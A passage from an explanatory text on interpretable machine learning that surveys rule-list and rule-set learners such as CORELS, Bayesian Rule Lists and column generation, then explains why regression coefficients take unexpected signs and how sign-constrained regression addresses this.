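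RIPPER's rules can also be longer than their accuracy requires. Pruning removes tests only from the end of a rule, so if later tests make the first one unnecessary, pruning can't delete it without deleting them too. The optimisation step can fix this by rebuilding the rule, but it changes one rule at a time, so it can miss a shorter rule set that requires changing two at once. Cohen designed RIPPER to be accurate and fast. Its error was no higher than that of C4.5rules, which turns decision trees into rules, on 22 of 37 problems, and it could handle hundreds of thousands of noisy examples.

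### Charging for each rule

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, took the other approach. Their program, CORELS, finds the decision list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The default at the end of the list is free. With λ = 0.01, each rule costs as much as misclassifying 1% of the cases, so a rule has to correct more than 1% of them to be worth adding. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 had a long stay:

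| List | Errors | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Default only ("short stay") | 200 | 0.200 |
| One rule | 120 | 0.120 + 0.01 = 0.130 |
| Two rules | 105 | 0.105 + 0.02 = 0.125 |
| Three rules | 98 | 0.098 + 0.03 = 0.128 |

The third rule corrects only seven errors and costs as much as ten, so the best of these lists has two rules.

The best list is hard to find because there are so many possible lists. CORELS builds its lists from a fixed collection of candidate rules, and even 122 candidates give more than 200 million ordered lists of four rules. It avoids checking most of them by calculating the lowest objective that any list with a given beginning could have. Suppose it has already found the list with an objective of 0.125, and a different first rule matches 300 patients and misclassifies 110 of them. Later rules apply only to patients whom the first rule does not match, so every list that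 begins with this rule makes at least those 110 errors. The objective of any such list is at least 0.11 + 0.01 = 0.12, and adding another rule raises this minimum to 0.13, which is worse than 0.125. CORELS can therefore discard every longer list that begins with this rule, including about 1.7 million lists of four rules.

Under another bound, every rule in the best list must match at least a share λ of the data. Deleting a rule that matched less would lower the penalty for length by more than it could raise the error rate. With λ = 0.01 and 1,000 patients, this excludes a rule that fits only the last six or seven patients, a group so small that perverse tests easily arise by chance. CORELS also uses the fact that the same rules in a different order match the same patients overall, so it keeps only the best order. Angelino and colleagues report that they could not solve most problems of a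 reasonable size without this step.

When the search ends, CORELS has proved that no list built from the candidates has a lower objective on the training data. This helps an expert who asks whether a shorter list would do as well. However, the proof depends on the candidates and on λ, and it does not cover accuracy on new cases. The objective also adds the same penalty for a rule with five tests as for a rule with one, so the analyst has to limit the length of individual rules when choosing the candidates.

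Angelino and colleagues applied CORELS to 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. They allowed at most two tests in a rule and set λ to 0.005. In seven of ten rounds of cross-validation, the program found this list or an equivalent one:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior convictions, predict a new charge.
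3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior convictions, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The lists were correct for 66.5% of the people in the test sets. COMPAS, a commercial tool that requires answers to more than 130 questions, was correct for 66.0%. Eight other learning methods, including RIPPER and random forests (which combine many decision trees), had similar accuracy, so on these data three rules did about as well as much larger models. None of these results is impressive, since predicting "no new charge" for everyone would be right about 54% of the time.

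The list also shows that a short, provably optimal model can still get the direction of a variable's effect wrong. It predicts no new charge for a 20-year-old woman with three prior convictions, because she matches none of the first three rules. A 21-year-old woman with the same record matches the second rule, so the list predicts a new charge, although most people would expect the risk of reoffending to fall with age. There may have been too few such 20-year-old women for a separate rule, which would have had to match more than 31 of the roughly 6,200 people in the training data. A user who wants a short model with effects in the expected directions has to specify both constraints.

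### Stating the expected length in advance

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, treated the length of a list as a matter of probability. Before looking at the outcomes, the analyst says roughly how many rules the list should have and how many tests each rule should have. Bayesian Rule Lists turns these two numbers into a prior probability for every possible list, in three steps:

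1. Draw the number of rules from a Poisson distribution, which gives the most probability to numbers near the expected one and very little to much larger ones.
2. Draw the number of tests in each rule from another Poisson distribution, leaving out zero and any number for which no candidate rules remain.
3. Pick each rule at random from the unused candidates of that length.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a list given the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data under that list. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of a complexity term and a fit term, so the prior again acts as a penalty on size.

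The third step strengthens the penalty on long lists. With an expected length of three, the Poisson distribution alone makes a length of six only about 4.4 times less probable than a length of three. But each additional rule also divides the list's prior probability by the number of candidates for that rule. When there are hundreds or thousands of candidates, a long list therefore has to fit the data much better than a short one.

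The program explores the possible lists by starting with one drawn from the prior and repeatedly proposing to move, add or remove a rule at random. After correcting for how often it proposes each kind of change, it always accepts a change to a more probable list and sometimes accepts a change to a less probable one, so that it does not get stuck. After tens of thousands of steps, the lists it has visited approximate the full range of probable lists. Letham and colleagues then showed the reader the most probable list among those of about average length, because the most probable list overall might be much shorter than a typical one.

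They used this method to predict strokes in 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The program had 4,148 variables to choose from, and the analysts set the expected length to three rules with one test each. One of the resulting lists gives the risk of a stroke within a year:

1. If the patient has paralysis of one side of the body and is older than 60, the risk is 58.9%.
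2. Otherwise, if the patient has a cerebrovascular disorder (which indicates an earlier stroke), the risk is 47.8%.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has had a transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke"), the risk is 23.8%.
4. Otherwise, if a carotid artery is narrowed or blocked but no tissue has died, the risk is 15.8%.
5. Otherwise, if the patient has had an altered state of consciousness and is older than 60, the risk is 16.0%.
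6. Otherwise, if the patient is 70 or younger, the risk is 4.6%.
7. Otherwise, the risk is 8.7%.

The list has six rules and a default, twice the expected number of rules, because the evidence from so many patients outweighed the prior. An analyst who needs exactly three rules would have to set a firm limit.

Lists like this ranked a patient who had a stroke above one who did not 75.6% of the time, compared with 72.1% for CHADS₂, a five-factor score that doctors already use, and 70.4% for decision trees. Random forests, which people cannot read, reached 77.4%. The comparison with CHADS₂ slightly favours the new lists, because they were learned from the same insurance database as the test patients, while CHADS₂ was calibrated on a different group. Averaging the predictions of all the lists the program had visited gave 77.5%, but left no single list for a doctor to read.

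### Searching for whole sets of rules

The same idea works for unordered rules, although an unordered model needs additional terms. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) proposed sets of independent rules and an objective with seven weighted terms. Two terms reward few rules and few tests. Two more reward little overlap, one between rules that predict the same class and one between rules that predict different classes. A fifth rewards having at least one rule for each class. The last two reward accuracy, one for rules that match few cases of the wrong class and one for a set that correctly covers as many cases as possible. The user sets the weights, so someone who dislikes contradictory rules can give more weight to the term for overlap between classes.

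This objective is hard to optimise. *PyIDS* (Filip and Kliegr) describes the method as relatively demanding to compute and presents a version that is up to several orders of magnitude faster. In *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018) could not run the original program in a practical time with more than 1,000 candidate rules. On the smaller problems where it did run, it was mostly much less accurate than other rule learners. In one task, classifying telescope signals, it was right 72.0% of the time and RIPPER 84.5%. But Dash and colleagues point out that they had to restrict the candidates and that the program was not designed for the kind of numerical tests they used, so the poor results may be due more to the implementation than to the objective.

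Dash and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need a list of candidate rules. All its rules predict the same class, such as a long stay, and a patient who matches none of them gets the other class. A rule's size is one plus its number of tests, and the user sets a limit on the total size. Within that limit, the program minimises the number of long-stay patients who match no rule, plus the number of rules each short-stay patient matches, added up over all such patients. A short-stay patient who matches three rules counts three times, because all three rules would have to be removed to correct the error.

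There are far too many possible rules to compare every set of them, so the program generates rules only as it needs them. This technique is called column generation, and it has four steps:

1. Start with a few rules, or none. Solve an easier version of the problem that allows the program to select a fraction of a rule.
2. From that solution, calculate a price for each long-stay patient, meaning how much the objective would fall if a new rule covered that patient. Calculate a price for each unit of size as well.
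3. Search for a new rule that is worth more than it costs at these prices. Add it to the collection and return to the first step.
4. When no such rule exists, choose the best set of whole rules from those in the collection.

Suppose a candidate rule matches eight uncovered long-stay patients, each with a weight of 1, and two short-stay patients. Each unit of size adds a penalty of 1.5. If the rule has two tests, its size is 3 and its net penalty is 2 − 8 + 4.5 = −1.5. The program adds the rule because this total is negative. If the rule needed four tests to match the same patients, its size would be 5 and its net penalty would be 2 − 8 + 7.5 = 1.5, so the program would leave it out.

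If the search for new rules finishes, the program can calculate how far its final set could be from the best possible one. For small problems, it can often prove that the set is optimal. For large ones, finding even one worthwhile rule can take too long, so Dash and colleagues used time limits, random samples of the data and a faster approximate search. A later paper on the same approach, *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021), also uses an overall time limit, and a program that reaches the limit stops without proving its set optimal.

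Dash and colleagues compared their method with RIPPER on 15 public data sets, choosing the size limit by cross-validation to get the best accuracy. The table gives their results for six of them. Size is the number of rules plus the total number of tests.

| Data set | Accuracy, column generation | Size | Accuracy, RIPPER | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 78.9% | 11.3 | 79.3% | 16.0 |
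| Diabetes (Pima) | 74.1% | 4.5 | 73.4% | 17.0 |
| Noughts and crosses | 100.0% | 32.0 | 98.2% | 32.9 |
| Income (adult) | 83.5% | 88.0 | 83.6% | 133.3 |
| Bank marketing | 90.0% | 9.9 | 89.9% | 56.4 |
| Telescope signals (magic) | 85.3% | 93.0 | 84.5% | 177.3 |

Column generation was at most about one percentage point less accurate than RIPPER on any of the 15 data sets. RIPPER's rule sets were slightly smaller on two of them, but on several others they were far larger for about the same accuracy. Much of a rule set can be unnecessary. On the bank data, another method in the comparison reached 89.7% accuracy with an average size of 2.1, which is roughly one rule with one test.

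Noughts and crosses is a good check because we know the right answer. The data set contains every possible final board, and the task is to tell whether the player with the crosses has won. There are eight winning lines of three squares, so eight rules with three tests each describe the game exactly, with a total size of 32. Column generation reached this size and perfect accuracy every time. Letham and colleagues also recovered the eight lines with Bayesian Rule Lists, while two decision-tree programs were only 94% and 90% accurate. A greedy tree has trouble here because if it splits first on the centre square, it has to learn the four lines along the edges separately in each branch.

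A rule set can be smaller than RIPPER's and still be long. The best set for the income data had a size of 88, because the analysts had chosen the size limit for accuracy. On a data set about liver patients, by contrast, the most accurate methods in the comparison selected no rules. They predicted the same class for everyone and were right 71.5% of the time, while RIPPER, column generation and random forests all scored slightly below 70%.

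### Rules in order and rules on their own

Counting rules and tests can hide how much a reader has to keep in mind. Each rule in a decision list applies only to cases that no earlier rule covers, so later rules are harder to read than they look. The sixth rule in the stroke list has one test and gives patients aged 70 or younger a risk of 4.6%. But a 65-year-old who has had a stroke falls under the second rule, with a risk of 47.8%. Written out in full, the sixth rule covers patients who are 70 or younger and have had no stroke, no mini-stroke and no narrowing of a carotid artery, and who, if older than 60, have also had neither paralysis of one side nor an altered state of consciousness.

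For this reason, *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) reports that rule sets are generally considered easier to interpret. A reader can start at any rule, but rules for different classes may still conflict, as with the earlier rules for sports cars and small cars.

Some models avoid both problems. In the Broward County list, all the rules predict a new charge and only the default predicts none. Changing the order of the rules can't change any prediction, so a reader can treat the list as a rule set. The sets that Dash and colleagues learn have the same form, so their rules can't contradict each other. But with these models, a reader gets reasons for only one of the two classes. If a patient asks why the model predicted a short stay, the only answer is that none of the rules for a long stay applied.

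The order of the rules also matters to an expert who wants to change a model. If a doctor deleted the second rule of the stroke list, the patients who matched it would pass to the rules below. Many would end up in the last two groups, and the risks of 4.6% and 8.7% would no longer be right. In a rule set, deleting a rule affects only the patients who matched it and the group that matches no rule.

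### Rules meant to be read singly

*Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning* (Yang, 2024) presents a learner designed for this kind of editing. Its truly unordered rule sets, or TURS, give each rule a probability instead of a class. When a patient matches several rules, the model estimates the probability from all the patients who match any of those rules. This makes little difference if the rules have similar probabilities, but if they differ widely, the combined estimate fits the patients badly and the learner gives the set a worse score. The learner therefore tends to choose rules that agree where they overlap, so a reader can treat each rule's probability as roughly right even when other rules also apply. The score is a description length, so it also limits the number of rules and tests.

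Yang tested TURS on records from the intensive care unit of Leiden University Medical Center. The task was to predict which patients would return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. About 7% did. TURS learned its rules from the records of 9,737 patients, with 550 variables for each, and Yang tested the rules on another 2,435 patients.

| Method | Rules | Average tests per rule | Ranking accuracy (AUC) |
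|---|---|---|---|
| TURS | 5 | 2.0 | 0.705 |
| CART | 25 | 4.2 | 0.690 |
| CN2 | 851 | 2.5 | 0.641 |
| C4.5 | 249 | 16.8 | 0.539 |
| RIPPER | 1 | 5.0 | 0.514 |

TURS had the best result by this measure, which the prostate cancer study also used, and it needed only five rules. However, its lead over CART is small, and the comparison rests on a single split of one hospital's data. RIPPER did almost no better than guessing, probably because it searches for rules that are right more than half the time. Even in the highest-risk group that TURS found, patients with high blood urea and rapid breathing, only 22% returned. When an outcome is this rare, rules that give a risk are more useful than rules that predict a class. The probabilities attached to the TURS rules also held up well on new patients, differing by 0.006 on average between the training and test data, compared with 0.041 for CN2.

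Yang then showed the five rules to one expert from the hospital, who objected to two of them. One rule identified patients with a risk of only 1.9%, and its first test was whether staff had measured platelets at least twice in the first 24 hours. The expert considered this variable irrelevant. The other rule had a single test, for a high white blood cell count, and gave a risk of 16.2%. For each objection, the program deleted the rule, kept the other four, and searched for a replacement that did not use the rejected variable. Yang made each change separately to the original set, and ranking accuracy hardly changed, going from 0.705 to 0.706 with the first replacement and to 0.704 with the second.

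These figures show that an expert can remove a rule from such a model with almost no loss of accuracy, but the replacement rules may be just as objectionable. In the first case, the program only swapped the number of platelet measurements for the number of white blood cell measurements. An expert who thinks the first number is clinically irrelevant will probably think the same of the second. In the other case, the program replaced a rule about high-risk patients with one about low-risk patients, whose only condition was a missing value for CRP, a marker of inflammation, in the last 24 hours. Yang measured the accuracy of the new rules but did not ask the expert to judge them, so the pilot provides no evidence that they were more acceptable. If an expert bans a single variable, the program can use a close substitute, and with 550 variables there will usually be one. The expert's objection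 probably applied to every variable that counts how often staff measured something, so the program would have needed a way to exclude the whole group.

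## Why do regression coefficients take signs that experts find wrong?

A linear regression has no tests or rule order for an expert to dispute. Each variable has one coefficient, and its sign is usually the first thing a reader checks. Pazzani and Bay (1999), in *The Independent Sign Bias*, used the records of 270 baseball players to predict their 1992 salaries from their performance in 1991. Ordinary regression gave this equation, with salaries in thousands of dollars:

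salary = −180 + 10 × runs + 5 × hits + 0.9 × on-base percentage + 15 × home runs + 14 × runs batted in − 0.8 × batting average − 18 × doubles − 39 × triples

In the equation for baseball players' pay, doubles, triples and batting average all have negative coefficients, although high values of all three are good. A double takes the batter to second base and a triple takes him to third, so both are better than a single, which takes him only to first. Pazzani and Bay point out that a player who followed the equation literally to raise his pay would always stop at first base.

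Doubles, triples and batting average each have a positive coefficient when used as the only predictor. Their negative coefficients in the multiple regression are therefore sign violations, meaning that the sign is the opposite of the one the variable has on its own. Ordinary regression produced at least one violation on each of the six data sets that Pazzani and Bay tried. In one of them, the regression implied that computer science departments with more publications per member were of lower quality.

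### Mullet's three causes

Pazzani and Bay take three causes of wrong signs from Gary Mullet's 1976 article *Why Regression Coefficients Have the Wrong Sign*. One is computational error. Some procedures lose precision when variables differ greatly in scale, such as batting averages in the hundreds and triples in single figures. Pazzani and Bay avoided this by standardising every variable (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation). In a later column for market researchers, Mullet wrote that software now calculates the signs correctly.

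Another cause is a coefficient too close to zero for its sign to mean anything. If an estimate is −0.8 and its standard error is 2, a new sample could easily give +1. The usual remedy is to leave out variables that don't significantly improve the fit. Pazzani and Bay did this with forward stepwise regression, which starts with no variables and repeatedly adds the one that helps most:

salary = −114 + 16 × runs + 17 × runs batted in − 59 × triples

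Batting average and doubles are no longer in the model, but the coefficient for triples is now even more negative. The program added triples only because they improved the fit significantly, so this remedy doesn't remove the problem.

The remaining cause is collinearity, or correlation among the predictors. For example, batting average and on-base percentage have a correlation of 0.81 in these data because every hit raises both.

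### How correlated predictors reverse a sign

Two predictors are enough to show how this works. Suppose we standardise the outcome y and the predictors x₁ and x₂. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of the two predictors with the outcome, and r₁₂ their correlation with each other. Setting the derivatives of the average squared error, (y − b₁x₁ − b₂x₂)², to zero gives two equations for the coefficients b₁ and b₂:

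r₁ = b₁ + r₁₂ × b₂

r₂ = r₁₂ × b₁ + b₂

The first equation divides the correlation between x₁ and the outcome into two parts. One part is the variable's own coefficient, and the other comes from its overlap with x₂. If we take b₂ from the second equation and substitute it into the first, we get

b₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂ × r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

The denominator is positive unless the predictors are perfectly correlated, so the sign of b₁ depends on the numerator, r₁ − r₁₂ × r₂. The product r₁₂ × r₂ is the correlation x₁ would have with the outcome if it added no information to x₂. When r₁ is positive but smaller than this product, b₁ is negative. Shimono (2026), in *Reading Multiple Regression from an Ellipsoid Inscribed in the Unit Hypercube*, proves that r₁ and b₁ have opposite signs exactly when 0 < r₁ < r₁₂ × r₂ or r₁₂ × r₂ < r₁ < 0.

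Suppose that x₁ is doubles, x₂ is runs and the outcome is salary, with invented correlations r₁ = 0.4, r₂ = 0.6 and r₁₂ = 0.8. Then

b₁ = (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.64) = −0.08 / 0.36 = −0.22

b₂ = (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.28 / 0.36 = 0.78

Doubles clearly correlate positively with salary but have a negative coefficient. The equation explains a share R² = r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ = 0.378 of the variation in salaries. Runs alone explain 0.6² = 0.36, so doubles add less than two percentage points. An analyst could drop doubles and lose almost no explanatory power, although their coefficient of −0.22 looks substantial.

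If r₁₂ were 0.6 instead of 0.8, b₁ would be +0.06. A variable's coefficient can change sign between two data sets that differ only in how strongly the predictors are correlated. When all three correlations are positive, only the predictor less correlated with the outcome can have a negative coefficient. For this to happen, according to Nickerson and Brown (2019) in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, r₁₂ must exceed the smaller correlation with the outcome divided by the larger. Here r₁₂ is 0.8, which is more than 0.4/0.6, or 0.67.

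Collinearity also makes coefficients less certain. It multiplies the variance of each estimate by 1/(1 − r₁₂²), the variance inflation factor, which is 2.8 in this example. With 100 players, the standard error of b₁ would be about 0.13, so −0.22 could well be due to chance. With 270 players, it would be about 0.08, making chance an unlikely explanation. More data can correct a sign that is negative by chance, but if the correlations in the whole population are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, it will only make the negative sign more certain.

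### What the coefficient measures

The coefficient of −0.22 means that, among players with the same number of runs, those with more doubles earn less. A reader who expects a positive sign is probably thinking of all players in the data, among whom those with more doubles earn more. In his column, Mullet describes this confusion as comparing a partial coefficient, which accounts for the other variables, with an expectation about the total relationship, which ignores them.

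In the full baseball equation, the coefficient of −18 for doubles is the predicted effect of one more double when the other seven variables stay the same, which is hard to imagine in a real game. Suppose a player hits a double when he would otherwise have been out. He gains one hit and one double, which lowers his predicted salary by $13,000 (5 − 18 = −13). If the double also drives in a run and he later scores, the prediction rises by $24,000 (14 + 10), for a net gain of $11,000. His batting average and on-base percentage also rise, but their effects nearly cancel out.

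Some surprising signs make sense once the reader knows which other variables the regression holds constant. *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?* (Kennedy, 2005) collects 40 examples, mostly from economics. In a regression of the prices of young racehorses, the mother's prize money had a positive coefficient and her number of wins a negative one. For the same prize money, a mother with more wins won races with smaller prizes. In another example, a family room appears to lower the price of a house. The regression holds floor area constant, so a house with a family room has less space for other things. To estimate how much a new 600-square-foot family room adds to the price, the owner has to add the value of the extra 600 square feet to the family room's coefficient.

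### When the unexpected sign is right

A variable can improve predictions by correcting another variable. Suppose an employer uses a written test to predict how well mechanics will work. Reading ability helps people on the test but makes no difference to their work. Suppose also that the correlations are those Nickerson and Brown give as an illustration: 0.44 between test score and quality of work, 0.60 between test score and reading ability, and zero between reading ability and quality of work. Linear regression then gives the test score a coefficient of 0.69 and reading ability one of −0.41.

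The coefficient for reading ability is negative because a good reader's test score overstates his or her skill, and the coefficient corrects for this. A manager might misread it as saying that good readers make worse mechanics. Reading ability is a suppressor variable, a type of variable that Paul Horst described in educational research in 1941. Including it raises R² from 0.19 to 0.30, so dropping it would reduce R² much more than dropping doubles in the earlier example. Its correlation with the outcome is zero, so strictly the coefficient's sign can't contradict the correlation's. In a real sample, though, the correlation would rarely be exactly zero, and if it were slightly positive, the useful negative coefficient would count as a sign violation.

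Confounding is another reason to keep an unexpected sign. A confounder is a variable that influences both the predictor and the outcome. Nickerson and Brown discuss a comparison of two kidney stone operations, open surgery and a keyhole operation through the skin. The table shows how many operations succeeded.

| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
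| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Keyhole surgery succeeded more often overall but less often within each stone size. Most of the keyhole patients had small stones, which are easier to treat. If we code keyhole surgery, small stones and success as 1 and their alternatives as 0, the correlations are r₁ = 0.057, r₂ = 0.204 and r₁₂ = 0.523. The product r₁₂ × r₂ is 0.107, which is larger than r₁, so the sign reverses. The coefficient of keyhole surgery is +4.6 percentage points when it is the only predictor, and adding stone size to the regression changes it to −5.4 points.

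A patient choosing between the operations needs the difference adjusted for stone size, because size was determined before the operation and affected both the choice of surgery and the chance of success. If no other difference between the two groups matters, the causal effect is negative, like the adjusted coefficient. We can't tell from these 700 patients which operation is better, because the adjusted difference is only about one and a half standard errors from zero. But the unadjusted difference is no more certain, and it compares groups with different mixes of stone sizes.

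Kennedy gives an example in which experts would expect the sign to reverse. Researchers asked a sample of women whether they smoked and found 20 years later that the smokers were more likely to be alive. The non-smokers may have been mostly older, and adding age to the regression resolved the problem. In these data, a coefficient showing that smoking is harmful would be a sign violation, because smoking has the opposite sign when it is the only variable. Doctors would consider that coefficient correct, but methods that require each coefficient to keep the sign it has alone would rule it out.

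### The same arithmetic with a different answer

The adjusted sign is not always the causal one. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, simulated the birth weight, current weight and blood pressure of 1,000 men. With birth weight as the only predictor, each extra kilogram at birth was associated with 1.86 mmHg higher blood pressure. When they added current weight, the coefficient became −3.71. Many studies of real people have found a link between low birth weight and later disease only after a similar adjustment.

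Here the added variable, adult weight, comes after birth weight. In the simulated data, an extra kilogram at birth goes with about 12 more kilograms in adulthood, and each of those kilograms goes with 0.465 mmHg higher blood pressure. This adds 5.57 to the −3.71 and gives 1.86 again. If heavier babies become heavier adults and their adult weight raises their blood pressure, adjusting for adult weight removes part of the effect of birth weight. The −3.71 is then the difference in blood pressure per extra kilogram at birth among men of the same adult weight, not the total effect of being born heavier.

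But an unmeasured factor, such as the parents' genes, might affect both birth weight and adult weight without one affecting the other. Tu and colleagues explain that adjusting for current weight would then be right. The correlations fit both accounts equally well. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, likewise treats the choice between adjusted and unadjusted figures as a causal question and warns against relying on statistical criteria to answer it. An expert who knows which variable came first and what could have influenced it can supply information that isn't in the data.

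### Doubting the model or the expectation

The easiest explanation to check is a mistake in the data. Kennedy repeats a story about economists who spent a seminar explaining a wrong sign and later found that their software had reversed the coding of the outcome. A single unusual case can also produce a wrong sign. In a regression on the 50 American states and the District of Columbia, infant mortality rose with the number of doctors. The District has many doctors and areas of extreme poverty, and the sign changed when the analyst left it out.

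A missing variable is harder to detect. Triples may have a negative coefficient because the fast young players who tend to hit them have little power to bargain over pay in their first seasons. If so, adding years of experience might make the coefficient positive, but this is only a guess because the equation contains only performance statistics. In a more serious example, asthma appeared to protect patients in a pneumonia model because the data did not record the extra care that patients with asthma received.

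An expert can estimate how strong a missing variable would have to be to reverse a coefficient's sign. *Reversals of Least-Squares Estimates and Model-Independent Estimation for Directions of Unique Effects* (2015) gives a condition that covers any number of added variables. For a single predictor, we multiply the added variables' correlation as a group with the predictor by their correlation as a group with the outcome. If the product is smaller than the correlation between predictor and outcome, the sign can't change. To reverse a correlation of 0.4, the two group correlations would have to be above 0.63 if they were equal. To reverse the correlation of 0.057 in the kidney-stone data, 0.24 would be enough. Experts therefore have little reason to trust the sign of a weak predictor, whether or not it is the sign they expected.

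The choice of variables matters most when there are many candidates. Hu and Yang (2026), in *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data*, prove that someone with a large enough pool of candidates can, with high probability, find one that reverses a chosen sign and still makes the result look statistically significant. Signs can also be unstable when nobody intends to mislead. Hu and Yang cite a study of economic growth that considered 67 variables in nearly 89 million regressions. Half of the 18 top-ranked variables changed sign more than 2% of the time. An expert has good reason to distrust a sign that depends on which of several similar variables the analyst happened to include, even if the coefficient is significant in the final equation.

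The expert's expectation is more likely to be wrong than the coefficient's sign when the data are sound, the coefficient is several standard errors from zero, and the sign stays the same across reasonable choices of variables. The expert should then ask whether the expected sign describes the variable's relationship with the outcome when other variables are ignored, and whether the added variables are confounders, like the size of a kidney stone, or consequences of the variable, as adult weight may be. Sometimes the theory is wrong. Kennedy mentions David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 finding that employment rose after an increase in the minimum wage, although standard theory predicted a fall. He advises researchers who can find no reasonable explanation for a wrong sign to try to publish the result.

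How much an unexpected sign matters depends on what people use the equation for. An agent who only needs a rough estimate of a player's salary can safely use an equation with a negative coefficient for doubles, as long as new players resemble the old ones and their statistics are related in the same way. A player who changes how he runs the bases, or a patient who chooses an operation, needs a coefficient that describes what will happen when one thing changes. Kennedy also warns against altering a model repeatedly until its signs look right. An analyst who does this will get the expected signs even when the expectation is wrong, and the expert who reads the equation will have no way to tell.

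## How can a regression be held to the signs that people expect?

Pazzani and Bay required each coefficient to be either zero or the sign it has when its variable is the only predictor, rather than adjusting a model by hand until its signs looked right. They called this requirement the independent sign bias. The expected direction comes from the data, as it does for globally predictive tests in rule learning, so no expert is needed. In monotone regression, an older method, the user specifies the signs.

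### Three constrained regressions

Independent sign regression still minimises the squared error, but it considers only equations that meet the requirement:

1. Calculate each variable's correlation with the outcome and record its sign.
2. Among the equations whose coefficients have these signs or are zero, find the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

The second step is a form of non-negative least squares, a standard problem for which Charles Lawson and Richard Hanson published algorithms in 1974. If we flip the sign of every variable that correlates negatively with the outcome, the requirement is that no coefficient may be negative.

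In the earlier example with doubles and runs (r₁ = 0.4, r₂ = 0.6 and r₁₂ = 0.8), ordinary regression gave coefficients of −0.22 for doubles and 0.78 for runs. Under the constraint, the coefficients are 0 for doubles and 0.6 for runs. When runs alone predict salary, the covariance between the errors and doubles is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.08, so any positive weight on doubles would make the fit worse. The constrained equation explains 36% of the variation in salaries, almost as much as the ordinary one.

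The stepwise version works like ordinary forward stepwise regression but skips any variable that would cause a sign violation. In the example, it would add the runs variable and then stop.

Both methods can leave variables out. Mean coefficient regression keeps them all. It fits a separate regression for each variable and divides each coefficient by the number of variables, which amounts to averaging the separate predictions. In the example, the coefficients are 0.4/2 = 0.2 and 0.6/2 = 0.3. They don't minimise the squared error, so we need the general formula for the share of variation explained:

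R² = 2(b₁r₁ + b₂r₂) − (b₁² + b₂² + 2b₁b₂r₁₂) = 0.52 − 0.226 = 0.294

Because of the division, this method would not match ordinary regression even if the predictors were uncorrelated, contrary to what Pazzani and Bay write. With r₁₂ = 0, ordinary regression would give coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6 and explain 52% of the variation, while mean coefficient regression would give 0.2 and 0.3 and explain 39%.

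The table shows the equations the methods produced for baseball salaries, in thousands of dollars. A dash means the variable is not in the equation.

| | Ordinary | Independent sign | Independent sign, stepwise | Mean coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −180 | −207 | −148 | −162 |
| Runs | 10 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Hits | 5 | 0.8 | – | 2 |
| On-base percentage | 0.9 | – | – | 1.1 |
| Home runs | 15 | 11 | – | 10 |
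| Runs batted in | 14 | 11 | 15 | 3 |
| Batting average | −0.8 | 0.33 | – | 1.2 |
| Doubles | −18 | 5 | – | 9 |
| Triples | −39 | – | – | 16 |

The three constrained equations have no unexpected signs, but dropping a variable can still produce bad advice. If a player turns a single into a double and nothing else changes, the independent sign equation raises his predicted salary by $5,000. If he then goes on to third base, he has one double fewer and one triple more. The equation omits triples, so the predicted $5,000 gain disappears, and a player who followed the equation would stop at second base. Only the mean coefficient equation adds more to predicted salary for a triple than for a double.

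### Error on new cases

Pazzani and Bay wanted equations that people would be more willing to use and that predicted as well as ordinary regression. They compared five methods on six data sets using five-fold cross-validation. The table gives the mean squared error on new cases and the number of sign violations in the ordinary equation.

| Outcome | Violations | Ordinary | Independent sign | Stepwise | Independent sign, stepwise | Mean coefficient |
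|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of dementia | 7 | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.297 |
| Car mileage | 4 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 30.8 |
| Baseball salary | 3 | 874,000 | 855,000 | 837,000 | 833,000 | 966,000 |
| Quality of computer science departments | 1 | 0.244 | 0.213 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.605 |
| Housing costs | 3 | 23.7 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 27.7 | 57.2 |
| Mortality (pollution data) | 5 | 3,530 | 1,600 | 1,820 | 1,780 | 3,300 |

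Independent sign regression had lower error than ordinary regression on five of the six data sets. For car mileage and baseball the difference was only 1% or 2%, which could easily be due to how the data happened to be divided. For mortality the error fell by 55%, because ordinary regression had overfitted badly. Ordinary regression's error was 895 on the data used to fit it and 3,530 on new cases, while independent sign regression's errors were 1,040 and 1,600 respectively.

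Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani (2025), in *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression*, prove a result that helps to explain these improvements. They assume that the variables are normally distributed, that there are enough cases, and that no true coefficient has the opposite sign to its variable's own relationship with the outcome. Under these conditions, the constrained estimates are on average at least as close to the true coefficients as the ordinary estimates are. The advantage grows with the number of variables that correlate with the outcome but have a true coefficient of zero. Ordinary regression gives such a variable a small positive or negative coefficient by chance, and the constraint removes those with the wrong sign.

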